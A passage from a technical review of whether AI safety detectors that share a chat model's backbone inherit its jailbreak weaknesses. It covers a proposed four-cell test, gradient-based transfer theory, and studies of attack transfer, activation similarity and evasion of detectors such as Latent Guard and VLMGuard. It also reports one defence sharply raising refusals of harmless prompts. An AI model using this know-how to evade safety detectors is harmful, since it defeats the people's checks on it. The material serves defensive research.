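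Bommasani and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a backbone. They trained classifiers to recognise earrings and necklaces in the same photographs of celebrities. Some classifiers started from CLIP, a pretrained image model, and used either a linear probe or full fine-tuning, while others learned from scratch. The classifiers trained from scratch shared no pretrained weights, so the researchers expected them to fail together least, but these classifiers failed together most. The researchers guess that they all picked up quirks of the one small photo collection, and that CLIP's broad pretraining made the other classifiers less prone to this.

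Among the classifiers that did use CLIP, probes failed together more than fully fine-tuned models, as expected. A second experiment used RoBERTa, a language model, as the backbone for four text classification tasks, and probes again had the most overlap in their failures. A light form of fine-tuning that left 99.92% of the backbone's weights unchanged had about as little overlap as full fine-tuning, which may change all of them. The number of shared weights therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much failures overlap. If the pattern holds for detectors, a LoRA detector may behave more like a fully fine-tuned one than like a probe. But these were ordinary errors, with no attacker. The text tasks also used different datasets, so their overlap could only be measured between groups of texts, not on individual texts.

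Training data had a clearer effect. In experiments on credit and census records, models trained on the same examples generally failed together more often than models trained on separate samples from the same population, though the two groups had nearly identical accuracy. A fair test of inheritance therefore has to hold the detectors' training data fixed.

### A test that isolates inheritance

The test needs two unrelated backbones, G and U, with a chat model and a detector on each. The experimenter builds attacks against each chat model and keeps 200 that got a harmful answer from it. Both detectors then score all 400 prompts. Neither detector plays any part in building the attacks, so the test measures only what carries over from the chat models. The miss rates might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

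| | Attacks built against the chat model on G | Attacks built against the chat model on U |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on G | 40% | 20% |
| Detector on U | 25% | 30% |

No single comparison in this table is enough. The detector on G misses more of the attacks against G than the detector on U does, but it could just be a worse detector. It also misses more attacks against G than against U, but the attacks against G could be better disguised. Both problems go away if one takes the difference of the differences:

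(40 − 20) − (25 − 30) = 25 percentage points

A detector that is worse across the board has higher miss rates in both columns, and this cancels. Attacks that are harder for every detector raise both miss rates in a column, which also cancels. The remaining 25 points are the increase in miss rate when the detector and the attacked model share a backbone. Two cells of the table have a shared backbone, so the 25 points are the sum of the effects for G and U, an average of 12.5 points per backbone.

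If the four cells are independent, the standard error is

√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 200] = 0.063

or 6.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 37 points. The standard error is largest when all the miss rates are near 50%, at 7.1 points. An average inheritance of 5 points per backbone would then usually go undetected, since it produces a difference of only 10. Halving the standard error takes 800 prompts per cell.

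The true uncertainty may be smaller than this, because both detectors score the same prompts and an analysis that pairs their results would normally be more precise. But if many of the prompts are variations on one template, there are far fewer than 200 independent trials, and the uncertainty may be larger. The interval also accounts only for random variation in which prompts were sampled. An experiment with two backbones provides only one comparison between backbones, however many prompts it uses, so a general conclusion would need several pairs of backbones.

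The experimenter should match the detectors on clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary, unaltered inputs. One way is to set both thresholds to the same false positive rate and check that the miss rates on ordinary harmful prompts are close. Matching is needed because the subtraction removes only a constant gap between the detectors, and real gaps are rarely constant. For example, an attack that adds 20 points to a miss rate of 40% may add only 3 to a miss rate of 2%. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models make more similar errors, which is another reason to match. The experimenter should also confirm that the backbones are unrelated, which can be hard to do from public information. On a second leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

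A further control is to repeat the test with fully fine-tuned detectors on both backbones. If the excess comes from the frozen weights of adapter-based detectors, it should shrink when training can change those weights. If it stays the same, the adapter is not the cause. A more likely cause is something that full fine-tuning also leaves in place, such as the tokenizer or features that did not need to change to fit the training data. This comparison needs more data, because the standard error of the difference between two excesses is about 1.4 times that of a single excess, or up to 10 points with 200 prompts per cell.

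The closest published design seems to be in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which compares a new detector with four existing guard models. One of these, MD-Judge, uses Mistral 7B and was included because it is from the same family as one of the new detector's backbones. All the guard models were scored on public benchmarks rather than on attacks built against each backbone, so the comparison can rank the detectors but cannot separate inherited weaknesses from ordinary differences in quality.

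### The first-order argument

Theory gives some idea of what the test might find. Let e be the embeddings of a prompt and f(e) the backbone's final activations, usually called features. The chat model's tendency to comply is roughly a weighted sum of the features, c·f(e), such as the score of a token that opens a helpful answer minus the score of a token that opens a refusal. A detector with a linear head also computes a weighted sum, w·f(e). We reverse the sign of the detector's output so that higher means more harmless, because the attacker then wants to raise both scores.

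A small change δ in the embeddings changes the two scores by approximately

cᵀJδ for compliance and wᵀJδ for apparent harmlessness

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the embeddings. For a probe on these features, J is exactly the same in both expressions. A LoRA adapter changes the feature map, so its J differs somewhat, but as long as the adapter's effect is small the two are nearly the same. The weights c and w come from separate training and may have nothing to do with each other.

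Now suppose the attacker considers only the chat model and may make a change of length ε. The most effective change is in the direction of the gradient Jᵀc. It raises the detector's harmlessness score by

ε × ‖Jᵀw‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients, Jᵀc and Jᵀw. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this formula for any two models, related or not, and found that it fitted their experiments on handwritten digits and other data. The factor ‖Jᵀw‖ is the size of the detector's own gradient. When it is large, any well-aimed small change moves the score a long way, which is ordinary weakness. The cosine determines how much of an attack on the chat model carries over. Inheritance, on this account, is whatever the common J adds to the cosine.

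An example with two features shows how large the effect can be. Suppose J multiplies changes in the first feature by 10 and changes in the second by 1. If the chat model's weights are (1, 1) and the detector's are (1, −1), the gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the cosine between them is 99/101, or 0.98. The attack carries over almost completely, even though the two sets of weights are perpendicular, because both scores depend on the feature that is easy to change.

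With detector weights of (−1, 1), which are also perpendicular to the chat model's, the cosine is −0.98, so the same attack now raises the detector's harmfulness score. If the chat model used only the first feature and the detector only the second, the cosine would be zero and the attack would not change the detector's score. Shared features therefore make transfer possible but don't guarantee it. If the features are much easier to move in some directions than in others, an attack on the chat model will probably also move the detector's score, but whether the score rises or falls depends on the detector's weights.

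An attacker who can compute the detector's gradient as well does not need transfer. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, analysed attacks on vision networks with one backbone and several output heads. For two heads with gradients of similar size, their theorem makes the effect of the best small attack on both together proportional to

√[(1 + ρ) / 2]

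where ρ is the correlation between the gradients. This is 1 when the gradients coincide and 0.71 when they are unrelated. A detector with an unrelated gradient therefore costs this attacker only about 29% of the effect. If small changes are any guide, the choice of backbone matters mostly against attackers who cannot target the detector directly, and much less against those who have both sets of weights.

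Attacks also transfer between models that share only their task. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far images of digits lay from the decision boundaries of different kinds of classifiers. A linear classifier's boundary was about 4 units away in the direction of the nearest image of another digit, and the other classifiers' boundaries were on average less than 1 unit from that boundary. An attack that slightly overshoots one boundary will therefore often cross the others. But they also constructed a variant of the digit data on which attacks failed to transfer between two types of classifier, even though attackers could fool both directly. Unlike these classifiers, a chat model and its detector have different tasks, so there is less reason to expect their boundaries to lie close together.

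### Large changes and discrete text

The first-order argument relies on a linear approximation. For a change of size ε, the approximation's error is at most βε²/2, where β bounds how quickly the score's gradient varies. Doubling ε doubles the predicted effect but quadruples the possible error. *TRS* (2021) uses this kind of bound to show that perpendicular gradients do not ensure low transfer. Two decision boundaries can run extremely close together even if the gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. Low transfer is guaranteed only if the models are also smooth, meaning that β is small. A low cosine at the original prompt is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe from attacks on the guarded model.

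Text poses a more basic difficulty because an attacker who can only type cannot add an arbitrarily small δ to an embedding. Replacing a token swaps its embedding for another token's, and there may be no token in the direction of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem with Android app data, where every feature is 0 or 1. The steps between real inputs were too coarse for measuring distances to a boundary, so they had to allow fractional values. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which deals with word substitutions that fool text classifiers, describes gradients as unstable once a substitution has flipped the prediction. Many attacks on chat models reword the entire request, and the gradient at the original prompt may not apply to the new one. The argument is a reason to run the four-cell test on such attacks, but it hardly predicts the result.

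### The case for inheritance and the case against it

It is easiest to see how a shared backbone can lead to shared failures at the input. In LoRA-Guard, the detector and the chat model use the same tokenizer and embeddings, so an unusual spelling that breaks a telling word into uninformative pieces does so for both. If this contributes to the detector's excess misses, a detector with the same tokenizer but a different backbone should show some of them too. If it shows none, the tokenizer is probably not the cause.

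A detector could also inherit weaknesses through frozen features. If the backbone gives a disguised harmful prompt almost the same activations as a harmless one, no probe on those activations can tell them apart, whatever examples it learned from. LoRA detectors have more room to separate the two, because the adapter changes how the final features are computed. But Elesedy and colleagues intend their adapters to build on what the chat model has already learned, which is why so few added weights are enough. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support, having found that attacks on chat models transferred more between models with more similar activations, though only within model families.

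Training a new probe on half of the missed prompts could test whether the frozen features explain the misses. If the probe catches the other half without raising many more false alarms, the features already contained the necessary information, and the fault was in the detector's training data.

The main argument against inheritance is that an attacker wants a useful answer to a harmful request, and the model can give one only if it has worked out what the request is. The content must then be present somewhere in the model's activations, however well the wording hides it, and a detector that uses those activations is well placed to find it. For example, if someone writes a request in a rare language that the guarded model understands and the unrelated backbone does not, the detector on the unrelated backbone would miss it, but the one on the shared backbone might catch it. If most successful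 attacks were like this, the difference of differences would be negative, and sharing a backbone would be an advantage.

An attack can also make a model comply without making the request look harmless. There is evidence that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so an input might suppress the refusal and leave the signs of harm in place. A detector can also have weaknesses of its own. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) fitted a linear detector at places in the network where it had looked for a direction associated with refusal. On one model, the detector flagged all 100 harmless prompts wrapped in a particular template, because it had learned to respond to the template. The paper concludes that a detector may be unreliable even at a point in the network where the refusal direction can be estimated cleanly. This weakness came from how the detector was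 fitted and need not match any weakness of the chat model.

The detector's own training data and head make this kind of separation more likely. LoRA-Guard's detector learned to reproduce crowdworkers' labels, which is a different goal from producing good answers. A detector may even catch an attack without judging whether the text is harmful. *RTD-Guard*, for example, looks for words that are unnatural in their context and needs no access to the internals of the model under attack.

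These arguments would be much weaker if the harmfulness score fell whenever an attack overcame a refusal, and fell further for detectors on the attacked backbone than for equally accurate detectors on other backbones. The case for inheritance would be doubtful if the difference of differences stayed near zero for several pairs of backbones, with intervals narrow enough to rule out an effect of a few points. Based on theory alone, inheritance seems most plausible for probes, which have no features of their own, and less plausible for LoRA detectors. Even for probes, the theory does not predict whether the effect is positive or negative.

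## Experiments on attacks that carry over between related models

The case for inheritance depends on attacks carrying over more easily between models with similar activations. Several groups have tested this on chat models, counting an attack as transferred if it also gets a harmful answer from a second model. In the fullest test, Wertheizer and colleagues compared activation similarity with attack transfer across 20 chat models, then trained some models to have different activations and checked whether transfer fell.

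### Comparing the activations of two models

Comparing two models' activations number by number makes no sense. The lists may differ in length, and the tenth number in one model has no particular connection to the tenth number in another. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how each model arranges the same set of prompts. Wertheizer and colleagues ran harmful prompts through each model and recorded the activations of the last token at the middle layer. These form a matrix X with one row per prompt. After subtracting the average row, they computed K = XXᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is large when the model represents prompts i and j alike. For two models,

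CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √[tr(K₁K₁) × tr(K₂K₂)]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Since tr(K₁K₂) equals the sum of the products of matching entries, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, with each written out as one long list. It is 1 when the models arrange the prompts identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 when the arrangements have nothing in common.

For example, a comparison could use four prompts: a question and a command about weapons, and a question and a command about fraud. If model A has a single activation, which is 1 for weapons and −1 for fraud, then a model whose single activation is 5 for weapons and −5 for fraud has a CKA of 1 with A. A model whose single activation is 1 for questions and −1 for commands has a CKA of 0 with A. A model with both of these activations, one for topic (1 and −1) and one for phrasing, has a CKA of 0.71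 with A.

### Similarity and transfer within and across families

Wertheizer and colleagues built attacks against each model for 100 harmful requests and tried them on the other models. They then ranked pairs of models by similarity and by how well attacks transferred between them, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.91 for 26 pairs within the same model family and −0.34 for the 52 pairs across families. Three other measures of similarity also gave positive correlations within families (0.57 to 0.74) and negative ones across them (−0.30 to −0.69).

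Attacks do not always transfer better between more similar models, probably because transfer depends heavily on how easy the target is to attack. NeuralChat gave harmful answers to between 60% and 82% of the attacks from every source, related or not, while Phi-2 gave none and Llama-3 gave them to at most 1%. Llama-3 and Qwen arrange harmful prompts in a similar way (the distances between prompts have a rank correlation of 0.72), but transfer between them averages only 2.5% over the two directions because both resist most attacks from other models. Llama-2 and OpenChat are much less alike, with a correlation of 0.11, but their transfer averages 28.5%. Attacks built on Llama-2 work 57% of the time on OpenChat, and none work in the other direction.

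The correlation within families has the same problem. Of the 26 pairs, 15 are from the Mistral family, 10 are from the Llama family, and the last is Qwen and Yi. The Mistral pairs all have a CKA that rounds to 1.00, while the values for the Llama pairs start at 0.92. Average transfer is at least 29% for every Mistral pair and at most 19% for every other pair. If the Mistral pairs take the top 15 places on both measures and the order is otherwise random, the expected rank correlation is about 0.73. Much of the 0.91 correlation may therefore reflect that the Mistral models are both very alike and easy to attack.

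Wertheizer and colleagues left out Hermes-2, a Mistral model that resisted most attacks built on its close relatives. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.78. They also assigned some models to families by the similarity of their activations, so Baichuan2, for example, counts as a Llama model although it does not descend from Llama. Gemma and DeepSeek belong to no family in this analysis.

Their transfer results can be used to calculate a rough version of the difference of differences described earlier, with chat models as the targets. The table shows average attack success rates for the models in the correlation, excluding each attack's result on the model it was built for.

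| | Mistral-family targets | Llama-family targets |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks built on Mistral-family models | 48.0% | 8.9% |
| Attacks built on Llama-family models | 43.1% | 7.7% |

The difference of differences is (48.0 − 43.1) − (8.9 − 7.7) = 3.7 percentage points, or about 2 points per family. The target family changes the success rate by more than 35 points. Attacks built on Llama models did slightly worse against other Llama models than attacks built on Mistral models did. The estimate has weaknesses because some Llama-family targets almost never fail, which leaves little room for any effect, and several members of that family do not share a pretrained backbone. The automatic judge is also imperfect. On a test set of 500 answers, it found 72% of the harmful ones, and 85% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

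Attacks carried over well between Starling and OpenChat, which represent harmful prompts almost identically. Attacks built on Starling succeeded 73% of the time against OpenChat, and attacks built on OpenChat succeeded 78% of the time against Starling, about as often as attacks built directly on each target. No other source did better than 58% against either model. Near-identity can thus matter a great deal, though membership of the same broad family seems to matter little. A LoRA detector on the guarded model's own backbone is probably closer to the near-identical case, at least in its activations.

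### Whether two models fail on the same attacks

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) used a measure of transfer that depends much less on how easy the target is to attack. They ran the same 10,329 adversarial prompts through 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful they were. An attack's strength on a model is its average score there. An attack succeeds against another model if its best score on that model is at least 0.5.

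For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well an attack's strength on one model predicts its success on the other. The area does not depend on how many attacks succeed, so a target on which 5% of attacks succeed can score as high as one on which 80% do. The measure therefore shows whether two models fail on the same inputs, which is closer to the question about detectors than a raw success rate is.

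Their measure of similarity uses 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 nearest other prompts according to each model's activations. They divided the number of neighbour relations that both models have by the number that at least one has. If the two models' lists of neighbours typically share 60 prompts out of 100, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but transfer between models with low similarity ranged from weak to strong. High similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for two models to fail on the same attacks. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, similar models usually have other things in common, such as their developer and training data, so these comparisons alone cannot establish that similar activations cause the shared failures.

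Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make models more similar. In three pairs from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless prompts. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14. The largest rise, from 0.28 to 0.42, means the two models went from sharing about 44 neighbours in 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong against the imitating model then succeeded more often against the model it had imitated. The imitator was not trained on the other model's answers to harmful requests, so it cannot have copied particular mistakes from them.

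This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlations, but it has two weaknesses. First, similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. Second, the transfer measure counts only attacks above a certain strength on the imitating model, and training can change which attacks qualify. If imitation made the model harder to attack, the attacks that still qualified might be ones that work well on any model.

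Imitation also makes it harder to find unrelated backbones for a test of inheritance, because one developer's model may have been trained on another's answers.

### Training a model away from its relatives

Wertheizer and colleagues tried the opposite intervention. Their defence, AnchorRep, adds a rank-32 LoRA adapter to every layer of a chat model. Training lowers the CKA between this model's activations and those of a second, frozen model (the anchor), typically on harmful prompts. Training uses 30 harmful prompts and no adversarial ones, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on a single GPU.

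Lowering the CKA alone damaged the model's answers to harmless prompts, so the training objective includes several auxiliary losses. One moves the activations of harmful prompts towards a direction associated with refusal. Two others keep the model's activations and next-token predictions close to those of the original model, with more weight on harmless and borderline prompts. For models that refuse weakly, a further loss trains them to reproduce example refusals.

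The test used about 2,000 attacks built on 20 source models, and the researchers checked the automatic judge's verdicts by hand. On Mistral, the attack success rate fell from 36.0% to 1.1%. On the other four models, it fell from between 1.1% and 2.9% to between 0% and 1.0%, so almost all the evidence for a large effect comes from Mistral. On HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, the rate fell from 11.8% to 2.0% for Mistral but rose from 5.4% to 6.4% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

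The defended models sometimes responded to an attack with a fluent answer that had no usable content, such as a description of an invented device, instead of refusing. The manual review counted these answers as failed attacks. This seems right for measuring harm, but a detector that checks answers might well flag them.

Attackers with full access to the defended model did better, so a model that resists nearly all transferred attacks can still be weak against attacks aimed at it. Wertheizer and colleagues tried five attack methods on each of the five models, with 100 prompts per combination. The defence lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations and raised it in none. Attacks that changed the embeddings directly still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time against the two models with 14 billion parameters. Someone who can only type cannot change embeddings, but a method that rephrases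 the request still worked 42% of the time on Llama-3, down from 50% without the defence. On Mistral, the defence made no difference to that method.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

An experiment by Wertheizer and colleagues casts doubt on the explanation they favour, which is that shared activations carry attacks from one model to another and AnchorRep stops transfer by removing what the models share. They trained Mistral with different weights on the CKA term and left the auxiliary losses unchanged. In the table, similarity is the CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts, and the last column gives the change in how often the model refused harmless prompts that look suspicious.

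| Weight on the CKA term | Similarity to the anchor | Transfer success rate | Change in refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32 points |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.0% | +76 points |
| 0.7 (chosen setting) | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4 points |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49 points |

Transfer disappeared even when the CKA term had zero weight. The auxiliary losses were enough, probably because they trained the model to refuse far more often. At the chosen setting, similarity was half as high as at zero weight, but transfer was slightly higher. In this experiment, the CKA term mainly let the model resist attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests. Wertheizer and colleagues describe its role here as containment, though they also call it the core of the defence.

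They report that the CKA term alone can bring attack success close to zero, but only at a strength that also garbles harmless answers. Attack success may therefore fall partly because the model gives few useful answers to any prompt. Two older defences that take no account of other models also cut transfer on Mistral, to 1.0% and 1.9%, but garbled 22% and 10% of harmless answers, respectively.

Results with different anchors add to the doubt. The defence also worked when the anchor was an undefended copy of the model itself. Across model families, less similar anchors tended to reduce attack success more, but within a family, more similar anchors tended to do so. Perhaps any large enough change in how a model represents harmful prompts disrupts attacks that rely on the old representation, whichever model the training moves it away from.

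One way to test the original explanation is to check whether the defence reduces success rates more for attacks built on the anchor than for attacks from other sources. With the final settings, success rates on Mistral fell to 3% or less for every source, too low for a useful comparison. In an earlier run with Qwen as the anchor, success fell by 45 points for attacks built on Qwen and by 29 points for the others. But these attacks had succeeded about 47% and 34% of the time on undefended Mistral, so both rates again ended near zero. A weaker version of the defence, without the auxiliary loss that rewards refusal, would be more informative.

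Developers could in principle use the same CKA term to train a LoRA detector so that its activations differ more from the guarded model's. If the detector inherits weaknesses because the activations are similar, this might reduce the inheritance while keeping the memory savings. Wertheizer and colleagues applied the method only to chat models.

### From chat models to detectors

A LoRA detector is a fine-tuned version of its backbone, so the closest parallel among chat models is transfer from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned versions. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that adversarial prompts built on a pretrained model worked better against its own fine-tuned versions than prompts built on unrelated pretrained models did. Fine-tuning for security does not always prevent transfer. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses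 Before They Reach Users* that attacks built on one model also worked against a separately released model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents.

It is unclear how far these results apply to detectors, which judge whether text is harmful, because the targets all generate text. In terms of the first-order argument, an attack may move the activations in a direction that affects compliance but not the detector's output.

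Similarity measures do not help predict whether an attack will carry over from a guarded model to its detector. A linear probe takes the guarded model's own activations as input, so the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the probe's input and the model's activations at that layer is exactly 1. But the probe's decision depends on its trained weights, which CKA does not measure.

Some researchers have attacked detectors themselves, but often to study a different question. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked four detectors that check images and text together. They aimed to make the detectors flag harmless images, which affects the false positive rate, not the miss rate.

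Angell and colleagues argue that safety training cannot fix weaknesses in a model's representations, and they recommend classifiers outside the model that developers can check and upgrade separately. An adapter-based detector only partly fits that description. Developers can replace it on its own, but it depends on the same backbone and, if it is a probe, on the representations that Angell and colleagues consider flawed. Their data would be a good starting point for testing whether this dependence matters, because they include the strength of each of the 10,329 prompts against 20 models. An experimenter could train detectors on several of these backbones and run the four-cell test.

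### Using transfer to expose an attack

Transfer can also help a defender. Checking the answer can reveal harm that the prompt disguises, but the guarded model must generate the answer first. The system in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses less computation by having a small chat model write several draft answers. An existing detector then rates the prompt together with the drafts, and the guarded model receives the prompt only if the detector passes it. If an attack on the guarded model also works on the small one, the drafts reveal it.

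Cai and colleagues tested how often adversarial prompts built against three large models transferred to six small ones with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. They used about 30,000 prompts, built for 50 harmful requests. The transfer rate varied considerably, but the share of unsafe drafts still differed enough between malicious and harmless prompts to tell them apart.

Writing several drafts makes up for unreliable transfer. If an attack produces a harmful draft only 20% of the time and the drafts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful draft in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But false alarms also add up. If 1% of the drafts for harmless prompts look harmful, a rule that blocks a prompt when any of its ten drafts looks harmful would block almost 10% of harmless prompts. Drafts for the same prompt also tend to resemble each other, so ten of them give less information than ten independent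 trials.

The baseline was Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's detector, used to check either the prompt alone or the large model's actual answer. Adding the drafts reduced the miss rate by 32.4% on average compared with checking only the prompt. Compared with checking the actual answer, it reduced the miss rate by 17.4% and the time from prompt to response by 97% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three methods were 98% accurate on harmless prompts, where the drafts added only 0.59% to the response time.

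The reductions in the miss rate varied widely, with standard deviations of 32.9% and 44.7%. No reduction can exceed 100%, so a standard deviation of 44.7% around an average of 17.4% almost certainly means that the drafts did worse than the actual answers in some tests. A service would need to know which attacks and models those tests involved before it stopped checking answers.

It is also unclear how much the method depends on weaknesses the two models share. Many very small models refuse unreliably, and one that never refused would reveal an attack even if it did not resemble the large model. The method could also fail on requests that only the large model can understand. A 125-million-parameter model might respond to a long or intricate prompt with harmless nonsense, leaving the detector with little information beyond the prompt.

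The result suggests that an adapter-based detector's inherited weaknesses may matter less when it checks answers. If an attack defeats the guarded model, the answer will often state the harmful content plainly, so the detector doesn't need to interpret the disguised prompt that fooled the model. This protection is incomplete because an attacker may also ask for the answer in a disguised form. And if the detector processes the prompt and answer together, the adversarial text can still affect the activations for everything that follows it.

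## Robustness tests of the detectors themselves

A harmful request may still be easy to detect even when an attack gets a chat model to comply with it. Researchers have tested this by running detectors on prompts that had already succeeded against a chat model, and sometimes by attacking the detector directly. Detectors that use the guarded model's activations are the best place to look for inherited weaknesses, because they share the most with that model.

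### Harmfulness and refusal inside a chat model

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a chat model still represents a request as harmful when it complies. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they recorded the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed marker tokens that the chat format places between the request and the answer.

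For each place, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless requests that it answered. They then compared the activations of the model's mistakes with both averages. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to the harmless one. At the end of the markers, the pattern reversed, so activations there mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

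The difference between the two averages at each place gives a direction, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. To test what each direction does, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations led the model to answer "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good evidence that the model's assessment of a request and its tendency to refuse can change independently.

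On Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1, so in the first-order argument, the weights behind compliance and the weights of a harmfulness detector can be nearly perpendicular. Attacks can still transfer when the weights are perpendicular, as the example with two features showed. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what happens under attack.

Adversarial suffixes and ready-made prompt templates generally weakened the refusal signal but in some cases left the harmfulness signal strong. Persuasive rewording sometimes changed the harmfulness signal too, so that the model represented a harmful request as harmless. A detector that relies on this signal would then fail along with the model.

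The choice of token may therefore affect how much a detector inherits its model's weaknesses. A detector that uses the last token of the whole prompt, including the markers, may partly measure whether the model is about to refuse, and so tend to miss the prompts that the model fails on. This could explain some of the overlap between OLMo2's failures and those of its detector, which used that token. Repeating the experiment with the last token of the request would test this explanation.

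### Latent Guard and a separate detector on the same attacks

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector, Latent Guard. Let h be the activations at the last token of the request, μ₁ the average for harmful requests and μ₀ the average for harmless ones. Each layer gives a score

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

and Latent Guard flags the request if the average over all layers is positive. The averages come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and there is no gradient training.

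Latent Guard was compared with Llama Guard 3 on harmful prompts that the guarded model had answered. Ordinary benchmarks do not measure the miss rate on such prompts, which is the conditional rate in the joint-failure formula. The table gives miss rates calculated from the published accuracies.

| Guarded model | Detector | Adversarial suffixes | Persuasive rewording | Prompt templates | Plain harmful requests |
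|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 100% | 24% | 55% |
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 0% | 58% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 1% | 93% | 50% | 63% |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 9% | 35% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 2% | 82% | 9% | 41% |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 0% | 25% | 47% | 45% |

Latent Guard had the lower miss rate in eight of the twelve comparisons and Llama Guard 3 in three. Latent Guard also raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that the guarded models had wrongly refused, flagging 0%, 22% and 8% of them, compared with 16%, 50% and 50% for Llama Guard 3.

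These results count against strong inheritance. If sharing a backbone made a detector fail whenever the model did, Latent Guard should have done badly on these prompts. It missed many of them, including a quarter to more than half of the persuasive ones, but the separate detector missed far more of those. Persuasive rewording seems hard for detectors in general.

The comparison cannot measure inheritance, because the two detectors also differ in their training data, method and threshold, but the study comes close to the four-cell test. Llama Guard 3 belongs to the same family as the Llama 3 chat model and is unrelated to Qwen2. On average across the four kinds of prompt, it missed 52% of the prompts that defeated Llama 3 and 33% of those that defeated Qwen2. Inheritance could explain this gap, but so could better-disguised prompts in the Llama 3 set. The Latent Guard built on Qwen2 missed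 29% of the prompts that defeated Qwen2, but the study lacks the fourth cell, its miss rate on the prompts that defeated Llama 3. A rate of about 47.5% would match the 18-point gap for Llama Guard 3 and show no sign of inheritance, while a much lower rate would be a reason to suspect it.

Latent Guard also held up when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the guarded models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. This narrow fine-tuning evidently affects how a model responds more than how it represents the request.

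The attacks in the table all targeted the guarded model's refusals rather than Latent Guard's score. An attacker who knew about Latent Guard could also look for inputs that lower the harmfulness signal, which persuasive rewording already does as a side effect.

### Attackers who know the detector

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMGuard*, directly attacked an activation-based detector for models that accept images as well as text. The detector is a small three-layer network whose input is the activations of the prompt's last token at one layer of the guarded model. It adds 0.25 milliseconds per prompt on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model.

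VLMGuard learns from unlabelled user prompts, most of which are harmless. It first gives each prompt, with activations f, the score

κ = (1/k) Σⱼ λⱼ ⟨f − μ, vⱼ⟩²

where μ is the average over all prompts, v₁ to vₖ are the directions in which the activations vary most, and λⱼ measures how much they vary along vⱼ. A prompt scores high if it lies far from the average along these directions. Prompts above a threshold serve as harmful examples for training the small network, and the rest serve as harmless ones. These labels can be quite poor. In one training set of 1,281 prompts, only six were malicious, and the score selected 20 prompts, of which five were among the six. The trained detector still reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 on the corresponding test set. Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, prompted to judge the same requests, reached 0.83.

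According to an automatic judge, the guarded model gave harmful answers to 98% of the malicious prompts in this test set. The detector's miss rate on successful prompts must therefore be close to its overall miss rate, as with Mistral earlier, so the test provides little evidence about whether the detector and the model fail on the same prompts. It is more useful for measuring how well the detector handles deliberate evasion. HiddenDetect and ASTRA in the table are two other detectors that use the guarded model's activations.

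| Test (area under the ROC curve) | VLMGuard | HiddenDetect | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Request moved from the text into the image | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Small changes to the image, with full access to the detector | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

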